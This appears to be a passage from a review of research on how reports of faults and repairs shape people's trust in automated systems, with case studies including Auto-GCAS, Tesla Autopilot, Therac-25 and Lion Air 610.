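The seventh study mostly avoids this problem. About half of its 800 participants read about an algorithm that chose pictures for an art gallery, and the rest read about a human curator. Some of the algorithm group read that 65 per cent of the algorithm's choices had sold, and others read that the share had risen from 55 to 60 to 65 per cent in successive years. On a scale from 0 (let a curator choose) to 100 (let the algorithm choose), the average preference in the algorithm group was 41 among those who did not read about the trend and 48 among those who did. The effect is smaller than in the fourth study, but it suggests that an upward trend in itself makes people more willing to let an algorithm choose.

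A change of name alone can also make people more willing to rely on software. In the sixth study, people decided whether to judge a picture's quality themselves or leave it to the software. 43.6 per cent chose the software when it was called an "algorithm", and 66.7 per cent did when it was called a "machine learning algorithm". They had no information about its accuracy in either case. The new name may reasonably have suggested a more capable kind of program, but it was not evidence that this program had learned anything about art.

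*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found a similar effect in five studies with 1,167 people, who had money at stake in tasks about finance or health. People used algorithms more when the algorithms had a "learning" label. As the accuracy of the advice rose past a certain point, use of the labelled algorithms also increased more than use of the others. This could mean the label helps people notice or believe an improvement, which would be more useful than raising trust by the same amount regardless of how well the algorithm performed.

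These studies used different tasks and measures, so they do not show whether watching an improvement has more effect than hearing about it. They also differ in how easily participants could have detected a false claim. Berger and colleagues' participants saw the true number of calls every time, so they could soon have noticed if the program had stopped improving. The people who chose the "machine learning algorithm" made a single decision and never found out how well it had judged the picture. An operator who reads "sensor replaced" in a log also has no results to check the claim against at first, but she does after running a few batches.

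### Drivers after an over-the-air update

People who use an updated system do not always learn what has changed. Car makers now send new software to cars remotely, and these over-the-air updates can change how a car steers or brakes. In the doctoral dissertation *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, Kim (2024) studied how well drivers understood driver assistance systems (ADAS) after such updates and how confident they were in their understanding.

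The effect of experience depended on the system. Drivers who had tried a collision-warning or collision-prevention system were more confident that they understood it, but they did not understand it better. Drivers who had tried a system that helps control the car during normal driving understood it better but were not necessarily more confident. This is probably because drivers see that system working all the time, whereas a collision system does nothing on most journeys. A few uneventful drives can make a collision system feel familiar without showing the driver when it will fail to brake.

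Drivers also found a new system easier to understand where it shared features with their old one, and harder where the two were inconsistent. So an update notice would probably help most by listing the differences. Kim measured understanding and confidence, not trust. Still, a driver who is more confident without knowing more may well rely on the system in conditions it cannot handle.

### Separating the report from the repair

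To find out how a maintenance report affects trust, experimenters would need to vary independently whether participants hear of a fix and whether the system has actually improved. This gives four groups, all of which would first see the system fail often enough to lose some trust.

The worked example of the pump controller shows how a careful person should respond in each group. The controller fails on 10 per cent of batches, or 2 per cent if a fix has worked. An operator who hears of a fix gives it a 70 per cent chance of having worked, as before. Suppose an operator who hears nothing allows a 5 per cent chance that someone has quietly fixed the controller. Each then runs 20 batches and gets the most likely result for her group:

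| Group | Failure rate she should expect at first | Result of 20 batches | Failure rate she should then expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears of a fix that worked | 4.4% | No errors | 2.6% |
| Hears of a fix that did not work | 4.4% | Two errors | 7.6% |
| Hears nothing, but a fix worked | 9.6% | No errors | 8.2% |
| Hears nothing, and nothing changed | 9.6% | Two errors | 9.9% |

Before the first batch, a false report should raise trust as much as a true one, because the operator has no way to tell them apart. After 20 batches, the two operators who heard of a fix should differ by 5.0 percentage points, and the two who heard nothing by only 1.7. Besides raising trust, then, a report should make people respond more strongly to what the system does next, because it gives them a reason to think the system may have changed. A report that raised trust by the same amount in both groups and kept it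 there would be working like an apology.

Existing experiments have tested parts of this design. Pareek and colleagues compared people who were told of a real improvement with people who were not. Participants in Langer and colleagues' experiment also saw a real improvement, but all of them were told that the problem of biased shortlists had been solved. Honeycutt and colleagues compared people who believed in updates that changed nothing with people who did not, but there was no breakdown beforehand. Some people testing the car's voice control were told of an upgrade after using a poor version and then got another poor version, but there was no comparison group without the announcement.

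No published experiment seems to have tested the case that matters most for maintenance, in which people watch a system fail, are told that engineers have fixed the cause, and then use it while it keeps failing as before. To learn how long a false report keeps trust too high, and whether trust then falls further than it would have with no report, researchers would need to compare this group with one that is told nothing while the failures continue.

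Such an experiment would be more informative if participants estimated the failure rate both straight after the report and again as they gained experience, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the report from that of the batches. The groups that hear of no fix should still get a message of similar length, such as a note that a technician has cleaned the display, because any message shows that someone is paying attention to the machine. The researchers should also record whether participants check the system's work, and tell them what share of reports of a fix are true.

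The experiment would have to be larger than Pareek and colleagues' study. Suppose a true report raised trust by 0.7 points on their scale and a false one by half as much. With ratings as variable as theirs, the researchers would need roughly 125 people in each of the four groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. An operator's response to a fifth report should also depend on whether the first four were true, and testing this would require repeating the cycle of failure and report with the same people.

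## Field studies of pilots, signallers and drivers

People who work with an automated system for years hear about its faults and repairs from colleagues, instructors and rumour as well as from engineers. Few researchers have followed operators for that long. The most thorough study followed US Air Force pilots using a system that can take control of the aircraft from them.

### A system that takes over from the pilot

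The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, steers an F-16 fighter away from the ground when a crash is imminent. Engineers built it for pilots who have become disoriented or fainted under high acceleration. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) explain how it works in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. The system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, projects its path and compares that path with the ground ahead. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control to the pilot.

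The designers followed three principles, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The order makes sense because pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, and an unwanted pull-up during an attack gives them a strong reason to do so. If a system could prevent 98 per cent of crashes, but its false activations led 30 per cent of pilots to fly with it off, it would prevent only about 69 per cent. A system that could prevent 90 per cent, and that everyone left on, would save more lives.

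To find out what pilots would consider a false activation, the developers had test pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The results suggested that an automatic pull-up should start no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground. Pilots need at least 2 seconds to react to a warning, so any warning early enough to save them would come too early to be acceptable. The engineers therefore made the recovery automatic.

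Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability in tests and its manoeuvre, which matched their training. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display, called chevrons, also helped build trust. They move towards each other as a pull-up approaches, so the pilot can anticipate it.

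### Trust before the system entered service

Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that some test pilots trusted Auto-GCAS more, even before flying it, because they thought highly of the people who had developed it. Pilots also said they were more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it than if an engineer or manager did. The dairy operator's trust may similarly depend on who tells her about a repair, as well as on what is recorded in the log.

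A system's reputation could also mislead pilots. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that Auto-GCAS did not work, based on the crash of an aircraft that did not have it. Some pilots believed they had flown with it when they had used a different system. Koltai and colleagues blame the confusion partly on similar names and the system's long development. Work began in 1984 with a version that measured height by radar and covered only some flight conditions. Later versions used terrain maps, and the 1.5-second limit came from tests in 1997. The stories a pilot remembered about an early version could therefore have been accurate but out of date.

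Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers, who described their trust as depending on test data. The engineers said their first impressions had little effect on their final trust. They came to trust Auto-GCAS after tests showed it would prevent 98 per cent of the collisions it was meant to prevent. Both engineers and test pilots spoke of "healthy skepticism", which meant withholding trust until they had evidence.

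The researchers asked both groups to mark their trust on Lee and See's graph, where a diagonal line represents perfect calibration. Most of the eleven test pilots who did so placed their initial trust well below the line and their current trust just below it. The engineers' answers were similar.

Koltai and colleagues treat this as evidence that trust became calibrated, but the pilots themselves judged both how capable the system was and how much they trusted it. A pilot who overestimated the system would probably still place himself near the line, because few people trust a machine more than they think it deserves. The marks show that pilots thought their trust had become appropriate. To check whether it had, the researchers would have needed to compare the pilots' expectations with test results.

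The test pilots had also worked on the system for a median of 2.5 years, and Koltai and colleagues warn that this involvement may have biased them towards it. Pilots who first encountered Auto-GCAS in their squadrons had not worked on it.

### Three years in the squadrons

The Air Force introduced Auto-GCAS into its F-16 fleet in September 2014, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. Operational pilots had put up "fierce resistance", in the words of a slide presentation, ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021). Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL* (the Air Force Research Laboratory), summarises what happened next, based on three yearly rounds of surveys and interviews between 2015 and 2018:

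| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Pilots who had experienced an activation | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |
| Knowledge of the system | Little, with much confusion | Growing | Part of pilot training |

In the first year, some units flew with the system off, and others switched it off for formation flights. Early errors had made pilots uncertain about it. Lyons notes that the key factors were what pilots thought caused the errors and what technical information they had.

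Technical information about the cause of an unwanted pull-up could improve a pilot's functional specificity and keep her from distrusting the whole fleet over one bad part. A pilot who hears only that a colleague's aircraft pulled up for no reason cannot tell whether the cause was a faulty part in that aircraft or software that every F-16 carries. Only the software fault would be a strong reason to distrust the other aircraft. Lyons does not compare pilots who received such information with pilots who did not, so the size of its effect is unknown.

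By the third year, nearly all the pilots had very high trust in the system, but about two thirds had never experienced an activation. Most of their trust must have come from something other than seeing the system intervene in their own aircraft. Some of it came from flying without unwanted interruptions. Pilots also gained experience with PARS, a function that lets them start a recovery themselves. Instructors told them to use it in training so they could feel the manoeuvre without first being in danger.

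### Stories and videos of saves

The other main influence on trust was news of saves, cases in which Auto-GCAS had prevented a crash. An early save strongly increased trust. Lyons calls a later save of a student pilot, recorded on video, the "tipping point", and says another involving a student and an instructor "sealed the deal". By 2017 the Air Force had confirmed four saves, according to ASASI.

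The four saves were most informative for pilots who did not know or did not believe the test results, and in the first year many pilots knew little about the system. Under the beta-binomial rule with a uniform prior, a pilot who knew nothing about the system and had heard of no failures should raise her estimate of its chance of preventing the next crash from 50 to 83 per cent. A pilot who already gave the 98 per cent test result the weight of 100 trials should raise hers only from 98.0 to 98.1 per cent.

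People tend to pass on dramatic stories and forget dull ones, so a collection of saves could give too favourable a picture of Auto-GCAS. The danger is smaller here than with most success stories, because a crash in which the system failed would be hard to conceal. But videos of saves don't show pilots how often the system would pull up unnecessarily on an ordinary flight.

### News that a fix was coming

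Pilots grew more concerned about unwanted activations in the second year, when they encountered a new kind. By the third year they knew a fix was coming. Lyons adds that they understood the problem, could predict when it would occur and had some control over it. Their trust was very high even though the fix had not arrived.

This news was closer to a promise of a fix than to a report of one. A careful pilot who heard it should have expected as many unwanted pull-ups as before until the engineers changed the software, and fewer after that. She might still reasonably have trusted the system in the meantime, because a predictable fault is easier to work around. Lyons's summary does not give enough information to separate the effect of the news from the effect of knowing when the fault would occur.

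The pilots had some reason to believe the promise. The researchers passed their findings to engineers, who used them to improve the system. According to MilitarySpot, a military news site, Lyons said his team looked for cases where Auto-GCAS interfered so that others could make it more effective. Pilots who had seen earlier complaints lead to changes would have had good reason to expect another. However, this complicates the study, because the people measuring trust were also helping to change the system.

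### What could explain the rise

Between the first and third years, pilots heard about more saves, learned more about the system, used PARS, experienced more activations and received better training. Any of these could have raised trust. No comparable group of squadrons flew with Auto-GCAS but without the videos or the technical information, so the surveys cannot show which mattered most. Lyons called the student video the tipping point, a judgement based on hundreds of interviews, but pilots may have remembered the video best simply because it was the most exciting part of the story.

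The group of pilots also changed between rounds. The three rounds covered about 500 F-16 pilots in all, many more than took part in any one year. Suppose 60 pilots in a group of 100 trust the system. Over two years, 20 newcomers who learned to fly with the system and trust it replace 20 of the sceptics. The share who trust it rises to 80 per cent without anyone changing their mind. Test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that younger pilots accepted automation more readily, so turnover is plausibly part of the explanation.

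Very high trust may not have been well calibrated, either. Auto-GCAS was not supposed to change how people flew, but three of the 15 test pilots said it would, and one reported being more comfortable flying lower. Koltai and colleagues feared that pilots would use the chevrons to judge how close they could get to the ground. By the third year, instructors had built the chevrons into training for strafing, in which pilots dive to fire at targets on the ground. This could be a sensible use of accurate information or the kind of misuse that Koltai and colleagues feared. Lyons does not report how low pilots flew before and after the change, which would help to settle the question.

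### Rail signallers and the importance of understanding

Pilots' knowledge of Auto-GCAS grew along with their trust in it, but so did almost every other possible influence on that trust. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) compared understanding with other possible influences by studying experienced operators who all used the same system.

The operators were signallers in four British rail control centres. They worked with Automated Route Setting (ARS), which sets routes for trains according to the timetable and decides which late trains should go first. Signallers can switch it off, but they usually leave it on and step in when they disagree with it, for example by setting a route before ARS does. ARS does not show which route it will choose next, so signallers have to predict its choice from experience.

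A researcher watched 21 signallers for 90 minutes at a time during late-afternoon traffic and recorded what they were doing every five seconds. Each signaller then rated 19 statements about ARS. The signallers spent between 1 and 19 per cent of their time intervening, and the amount varied widely even between people who worked at the same desk with almost the same trains.

Balfe and colleagues compared the eight signallers who had intervened least with the five who had intervened most, relative to others at the same desk. Those who intervened least agreed more strongly that they understood how ARS works and why it makes its decisions. They also gave higher ratings for overall trust, the information ARS provides and being able to rely on it to function properly. The two groups' ratings of its competence did not differ significantly.

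Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems, and that trust in them may be fundamentally different from trust in the laboratory. But their finding about understanding and the laboratory finding that reliability is the main driver of trust can both be true. The laboratory finding comes largely from experiments in which researchers made some machines more reliable than others. The signallers all used the same system, so differences in how well they understood it could explain why some trusted it more than others, but differences in its reliability could not.

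The evidence that understanding was the strongest influence is also weak. The *t* statistics for the two statements about understanding were 2.85 and 2.78, compared with 2.43 for the one about reliability. With only 13 people in the comparison, these values are too close to rank. Balfe and colleagues also tested 19 statements against three kinds of activity, for a total of 57 comparisons. They found nine significant results, when about three would be expected by chance if there were no real relationships. There is probably a real pattern, but any particular result could be due to chance.

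It is also unclear whether understanding ARS leads signallers to step in less or the reverse. Signallers who understand it may step in less because they can see the reasons for its choices. Or those who step in less may understand it better because they let it finish and see how things turn out. The second explanation resembles the loop in which an operator who stays in manual control learns nothing about the automation. The signallers also rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether their ratings were accurate.

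Some of the interventions that Balfe and colleagues describe as disuse may have been good calibration. Signallers agreed that ARS works well when trains run normally and strongly disagreed that it copes well with disruption, so a signaller who steps in when trouble is developing may be using it correctly. To find out, the researchers would have needed to record whether the interventions reduced delays. The average response to "I trust ARS" was neutral, but a single rating cannot show whether signallers trusted the system in some conditions and not in others.

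One signaller also behaved very differently in two observations at the same desk, although trains ran smoothly on both days. An observation of an hour and a half may be too short to show how much a person usually intervenes.

### Why pilots take over from a system they trust

A person may be willing to leave a system in control at one moment and not at the next. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined this using more than 200 hours of tests between 2021 and 2023. The aircraft was a small two-seater that could taxi, take off, fly and land by itself. A safety pilot could take over from on board or from the ground.

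Wang and colleagues distinguish a person's trust in a system from her threshold, the amount of trust she needs to leave the system in control. She takes over when her threshold rises above her trust. Suppose a pilot's trust is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and her threshold is 0.4 in level flight and 0.8 during landing. She will leave the system on in level flight and land the aircraft herself, although her trust in it has not changed.

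The threshold was lowest when the aircraft was taxiing, since it moved slowly and little could go wrong. It rose during take-off and was highest during landing, and in both phases pilots' hands hovered over the switch to disengage the system. In level flight, trust grew slowly, because the system flew more smoothly than the pilots and followed the planned path more precisely. Earlier experience with ordinary autopilots probably helped too.

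Some of the system behaviour that lowered pilots' trust had little to do with safety, and engineers who watched it thought the system was working as intended. If the nose dipped suddenly just after take-off, pilots became stressed and trusted the system less, even when the movement was safe. Some preferred to taxi by hand because the system accelerated and braked too gently for their liking.

Knowing what the system could do did not always overcome pilots' discomfort. To measure how the aircraft responded, the pilot or the system had to move its controls back and forth at increasing speeds, which felt like a rollercoaster. Pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the system was, although they knew it had finer control. Operators may therefore believe an engineer who tells them a machine is more precise than they are, and still not hand over control.

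Wang and colleagues do not compare pilots' trust before and after any of the adjustments the engineers made to the control software during the campaign. Such a comparison could have shown how pilots respond to a changed system.

The trust levels were also reconstructed afterwards. Three engineers and two pilots watched recordings of their own tests and estimated how much they had trusted the system at the time. They based these estimates partly on when the pilot had taken over and where his hands were, so using the estimates to explain why he took over is circular. The distinction between trust and threshold is still useful because it offers a reason why trust ratings predict reliance so poorly. Several members of the research team worked for Ribbit, the company that developed the system.

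### Whether distrust of one drone spreads to others

Pilots may soon have to supervise several automated aircraft at once, so it matters whether an error by one reduces their trust in the rest. Keller and Rice found in 2009 that people trusted reliable aids less when they used them alongside unreliable ones. Muir and Moray, by contrast, found that distrust of a pump did not spread to independent components.

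Lyons, Mator and three other researchers studied experienced fighter pilots' trust in drones, using a realistic cockpit simulator. *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* (UAVs are drones), by Mator and Piper, describes the design. Each pilot flew six missions with four drones. In four of the missions, one drone lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report the error within 20 seconds, a controller told him about it. He then chose one drone to attack a ground target, and afterwards rated his trust in the drones.

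Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports that one drone's error did not significantly lower 13 pilots' trust in the others. The unreliable drone demanded more mental effort than the reliable ones. In some missions the drones belonged to two types, called SNAKE and LION, but this made no significant difference either.

The study does not rule out distrust spreading among experts. A simple comparison of 13 people's ratings has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if it is large (Cohen's *d* of about 0.85). The error was also mild and corrected itself. A drone that fired at the wrong target might well have changed pilots' views of the other three. Lyons told Dolan that the sample was small and that other researchers needed to repeat the study.

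The pilots may also have been wrong to distrust only the faulty drone. Their response was well calibrated only if the fault was specific to that drone, which depends on what caused it, as with the early errors of Auto-GCAS. A pilot who does not know the cause should trust drones of the same type a little less, and drones of a different type less only if they might share the fault.

### Tesla drivers and software updates

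Drivers usually have no engineers or instructors to ask about a fault. *Investigating Driver Experience and Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays in Autonomous Vehicles* (Dikmen, 2017) reports an April and May 2016 survey of Tesla owners about Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed under the driver's supervision. Tesla had released Autopilot only the previous October, as an over-the-air update.

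The 109 Autopilot users rated their current trust at 4.02 out of 5 on average, and recalled an initial trust of 2.83. Those who trusted it more also used it more often, with a correlation of 0.52. This is higher than the correlation between trust and use in Jieun Lee's pasteurization plant, though the drivers reported their own use as well as their trust.

Trust was high even though 62 per cent of the users said the car had done something unexpected on Autopilot. About three quarters of the incidents they described involved lanes, such as the car swerving or trying to take an exit. Almost all the drivers took over, and most switched Autopilot on again afterwards. None of the incidents caused harm, which may explain why drivers did not consider them very risky.

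Drivers who had experienced an incident trusted Autopilot less than those who had not, but they also recalled trusting it less at the start. Dikmen thinks they were probably warier from the beginning and so more likely to notice problems or test the system's limits. Alternatively, the incident may have changed how they remembered their initial trust. Only a survey that asked drivers about their trust when they first got Autopilot, and again later, could distinguish these explanations.

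The overall rise in trust has the same weakness, since it depends on drivers remembering how they felt months earlier. Owners who tried Autopilot and gave it up were less likely to fill in a survey about it, so the average may leave out those whose trust fell furthest. Tesla could also change the software between a driver's first use and the survey, and some of the increase may have been a response to a better system. Controlled studies of vehicle updates avoid some of these problems, but they do not cover months of ordinary driving.

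Dikmen also asked how owners had learned about the update that brought Autopilot to their cars. Seventy-nine per cent had read the release notes, 74 per cent had used online forums and only 7 per cent had asked the company's representatives. Seventy per cent had used at least two sources. The figures for Summon, a feature that parks the car with nobody inside, were similar.

Dikmen suggests that release notes gave drivers an incomplete understanding, and that drivers wanted to know how the stated limitations showed up on real roads. The figure for forums is probably too high for Tesla owners in general, because Dikmen recruited some participants through forums. The question also concerned updates that added new features. Owners might consult fewer sources, or none, after an update that claimed only to fix a fault.

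Owners who look can find evidence from other drivers that would take one owner years to gather. Suppose a fault used to occur once in 1,000 drives. To be 95 per cent confident that an update had made it rarer, a driver would need about 3,000 drives without the fault, which would take about four years at two drives a day. Together, 1,500 owners would complete that many in a day. But drivers seldom post about uneventful drives, so a reader who sees three complaints after an update also needs to know how many cars received it.

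## Accident reports and maintenance logs: when news of a fault or repair misleads

Tesla owners learn about updates from release notes and one another. Airline pilots have a more formal source, the aircraft's technical log, where crews record faults and engineers record repairs. Accident investigators have used such records to work out how people came to rely on a machine that was still dangerous, notably after a series of radiation overdoses in the 1980s and an airliner crash in 2018.

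### What a technical log contains

Commercial operators in Britain must keep a technical log for every aircraft. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's rule *M.A.306 Aircraft technical log system* requires the log to contain safety information about each flight, the current certificate releasing the aircraft to service, a statement of what maintenance is due next, and instructions for getting maintenance support. The log must also list any deferred defects (known faults that engineers have put off repairing) that affect how the aircraft operates.

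Under the CAA's guidance in *AMC M.A.306(a) Aircraft technical log system*, the commander of a flight enters every known fault that affects safe operation, then dates and signs the entry. If nothing went wrong, the commander can note this and sign the entry, which keeps the record continuous. After repairing a fault, engineers add a release certificate that identifies the fault. The entry for each deferred defect includes the date the defect first occurred and a reference to the original report.

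The Swedish Transport Agency's *Guide* (Transportstyrelsen, 2025) covers how operators under the equivalent EU rules use and keep the log. The pre-flight inspection includes checking the log for deferred defects that could affect the flight. Operators must keep 36 months of entries, and anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original visible. A later reader can therefore see if an engineer first blamed one part and then another.

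Each kind of entry gives the next crew a different reason to rely on the aircraft or to be wary of it:

| Entry | What the next crew can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fault reported | What the last commander saw go wrong | Anything the commander missed or thought unimportant |
| Action taken | What engineers changed | Whether the change dealt with the cause |
| Test passed | That one check found no fault | Faults that the check cannot detect |
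| Signed release | That an authorised person judged the aircraft fit to fly | How sure that person was of the diagnosis |
| Deferred defect | Which equipment not to rely on | Whether the fault affects anything else |
| No faults, signed | That the commander had nothing to report | Faults that did not show themselves on that flight |

The signed "no faults" entry is useful because a blank page could follow either a flight without faults or one whose faults the crew didn't log. Suppose a fault appears on 10 per cent of flights and crews log it 60 per cent of the time. After a flight with no entry, there is about a 4 per cent chance that the fault appeared. If crews log it 95 per cent of the time, the chance is about 0.5 per cent.

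A passed test is evidence that a repair worked only if a bad repair would probably have failed it. Suppose the dairy operator gives a repair a 70 per cent chance of having worked, and good repairs always pass the test. A pass should raise her confidence to 96 per cent if the test catches nine bad repairs out of ten, but should leave it at 70 per cent if the test cannot detect the fault. To know which kind of test was run, she would need to know what the technician tested and what the readings were, but the CAA's guidance on the log does not list test readings as a separate item.

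### Therac-25: repairing a fault that nobody had found

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner reconstructed these accidents in detail in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays, and needed a far stronger beam to make X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment type, and three small switches signalled the turntable's position to the computer.

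In July 1985, an operator in Hamilton, Ontario, began a treatment, and the machine stopped after five seconds. The display showed the error "H-tilt" and indicated that the patient had received no dose. Operators were used to stops like this, so the operator pressed the key to proceed. The machine stopped again, and after the fifth stop it would not continue. A hospital technician found nothing wrong with it, but the patient had received a massive overdose.

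AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected that one of the turntable switches had briefly failed, and found that a single wrong signal could give the computer the wrong turntable position. They changed the design to tolerate one such error, and AECL claimed that this had made the system at least 100,000 times safer. In its final report to the US regulator, however, AECL admitted that it could not be sure what had caused the accident.

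The figure of 100,000 compared the new switch design with the old one, so it applied to the risk of an overdose only if the switch had been the cause. If the engineers were 90 per cent sure that it was, there was still a 10 per cent chance that the danger had not changed, and the expected risk fell by a factor of only about 10. Even with 99 per cent certainty, it would have fallen by a factor of only about 100.

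The switch was probably not the cause. Leveson and Turner think a software error was more likely, because the Hamilton accident closely resembled a later one that investigators traced to software. *The Therac-25 Incidents* adds that the machine's first safety analysis had left out the software, and that when problems began, people assumed the hardware was at fault and investigated only the hardware.

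### What AECL told the clinics

Soon after the Hamilton accident, AECL wrote to users in the United States, asking them to check the turntable's position by eye before each treatment and to stop if they got an H-tilt message with an incorrect dose reading. The letter did not mention that a patient had been injured. Once AECL had modified the machines, it told users they could return to normal procedures.

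Four more overdoses followed. In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped reddening of the skin after treatment on a modified Therac-25. The staff suspected the machine and wrote to AECL. AECL replied that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused the damage, and that it knew of no similar cases. The staff attributed the injury to an unknown cause.

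In March 1986, a machine in Tyler, Texas, stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and a reading far below the intended dose. The operator pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second burst of radiation. AECL's engineers could not reproduce this fault either. They told the clinic that the machine could not overdose a patient and that they knew of no other overexposures. They suggested an electrical problem, but the clinic looked for one, found none and put the machine back into service. Four days later it gave another patient a fatal overdose.

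The clinic's physicist and the operator then worked out how to reproduce the message. The message appeared when the operator edited the treatment settings quickly, which the software could not handle correctly. In January 1987 a different software error caused a second overdose in Yakima.

It is hard to tell whether news of the switch repair made operators more willing to press the key. The Hamilton operator had pressed it before the repair, and the frequent harmless stops are enough to explain why. One operator testified that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible. The effect of AECL's assurances is clearer after the injuries. Staff in Yakima and Tyler had good reason to suspect the machine, but when they asked AECL, it wrongly told them to look for another cause.

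The clinics could not have checked the repair from their own experience. The eleven Therac-25s delivered six overdoses in just under 20 months, or about one per machine every three years. At that rate, a clinic had about a 70 per cent chance of a year without an overdose even if the modification had achieved nothing. Clinics therefore needed to hear about accidents elsewhere, and only AECL was in a position to collect those reports.

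### Lion Air 610: a repair that introduced a new fault

Lion Air flight 610, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives the aircraft's log entries for the preceding days. On several flights since 26 October, warning flags had replaced the speed and altitude readings on the captain's display.

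Engineers ran a self-test after each report. The first two tests passed. The next two failed at first, then passed after the engineers reset some circuit breakers. The flags kept coming back because an angle-of-attack sensor on the left side of the fuselage was faulty. The sensor, which measured the angle at which the wing meets the air, failed only when it was cold and worked normally on two short, low flights.

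An engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the sensor on 28 October. The new sensor fixed the original problem, but it read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it the year before.

The engineer did not have the recommended test equipment, and the approved alternative was to move the sensor's vane to three positions and compare the readings on one of the aircraft's computers. The engineer reported a satisfactory result but did not write down the readings, although the maintenance company's procedures required it. US investigators and Boeing later tried this method on a sensor misaligned by 33 degrees, and it revealed the error. KNKT concluded that it could have caught the 21-degree error too. The engineer gave KNKT photographs as proof of the test, but they showed a different aircraft. KNKT could not establish whether the engineer had done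 the test properly.

That evening, the engineer told the captain of the next flight, to Jakarta, about the new sensor and the test. The captain also read in the log that the problem had been resolved, and believed it.

As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, and it continued for about 96 minutes, until landing. The shaking came from the stick shaker, a device that warns pilots that the wing is about to lose lift. The captain handed control to the first officer, compared the displays and found that his own was wrong. KNKT suggests that he acted so quickly because he knew about the earlier faults on his side and the new sensor. He had been wrong to think the repair had worked, but knowing about it probably helped him find the problem.

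The aircraft's nose then began to drop repeatedly. An automatic system called MCAS was moving the horizontal tail because the faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS, which Boeing had designed to rely on one sensor. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit as a passenger, warned that the aircraft was diving. After 12 activations of MCAS, the captain turned off the electric motor that moves the tail, using two cutout switches. He later turned it back on, but the nose-down movement returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again. The crew adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight.

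### What the captain left out of the log

After landing, the captain logged three warnings: the two speed readings disagreed, the two altitude readings disagreed, and a light had come on for the system that controls how heavy the column feels. He did not mention the stick shaker, the uncommanded movement of the tail or the cutout switches, which the crew had returned to their normal position.

He left out the stick shaker because he thought the disagreement between the speed readings had caused it. KNKT says the entry was incomplete because he did not fully understand how the failures were related. In effect, he reported his diagnosis instead of everything he had observed. The airline's manual listed stall warnings among the events that crews had to report.

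He did record one of the missing facts in an electronic report to the airline's safety department, writing that the automatic trim had been "running to the wrong direction". The department acknowledged the report at about 8.30 the next morning, two hours after the crash. He sent the same account to the duty management pilot, who took it for an everyday technical problem.

Working from the log entry, the engineer in Jakarta flushed the tubes that measure air pressure, cleaned an electrical connector, tested both systems and released the aircraft at 2.30 in the morning. Neither repair could have corrected the sensor, and the troubleshooting instructions for the reported warnings did not include checking its readings. The instructions for another warning, "AOA DISAGREE", did include this check, but because of a software mistake, that warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display that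 Lion Air had not bought.

The next crew could have learned from the log about the earlier flags, the new sensor, the previous evening's warnings and the repairs, but not that the column had shaken all the way from Denpasar, that the tail had moved by itself or that using two switches had stopped the movement. They may not have used even the information in the log. The cockpit voice recorder picked up a discussion of a deferred item but no discussion of the recent faults.

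The stick shaker activated again just after take-off, and MCAS again pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer without explaining what he had been doing. The first officer's corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea about a minute later.

Missing entries had also made it harder to see that the original fault kept returning. The maintenance company classed a problem as repetitive if it occurred three times in 30 days. According to KNKT's analysis, the flight recorder showed three occurrences of the speed and altitude flags, but crews had logged only two. The aircraft's maintenance computer also stored a fault history, but the company did not use it to monitor repetitive problems.

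### Entries that would have justified less reliance

AECL confidently reported a diagnosis it had not proven. It would have done better to tell the clinics that a patient had received a massive overdose while the display showed no dose, that its engineers had not reproduced the fault, and that they had changed the switches as a precaution. Users could then have treated the repair as one possible solution and kept the temporary checks in place.

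The instruction to stop would also have needed to cover more than H-tilt. In Tyler the message was Malfunction 54, and an operator watching only for H-tilt would have had no reason to connect the two. Since nobody knew the cause, the safer instruction was to stop whenever the machine paused with an unexpected dose reading, whatever the message. That would have interrupted many harmless treatments, but the interruptions would have done far less harm than another overdose.

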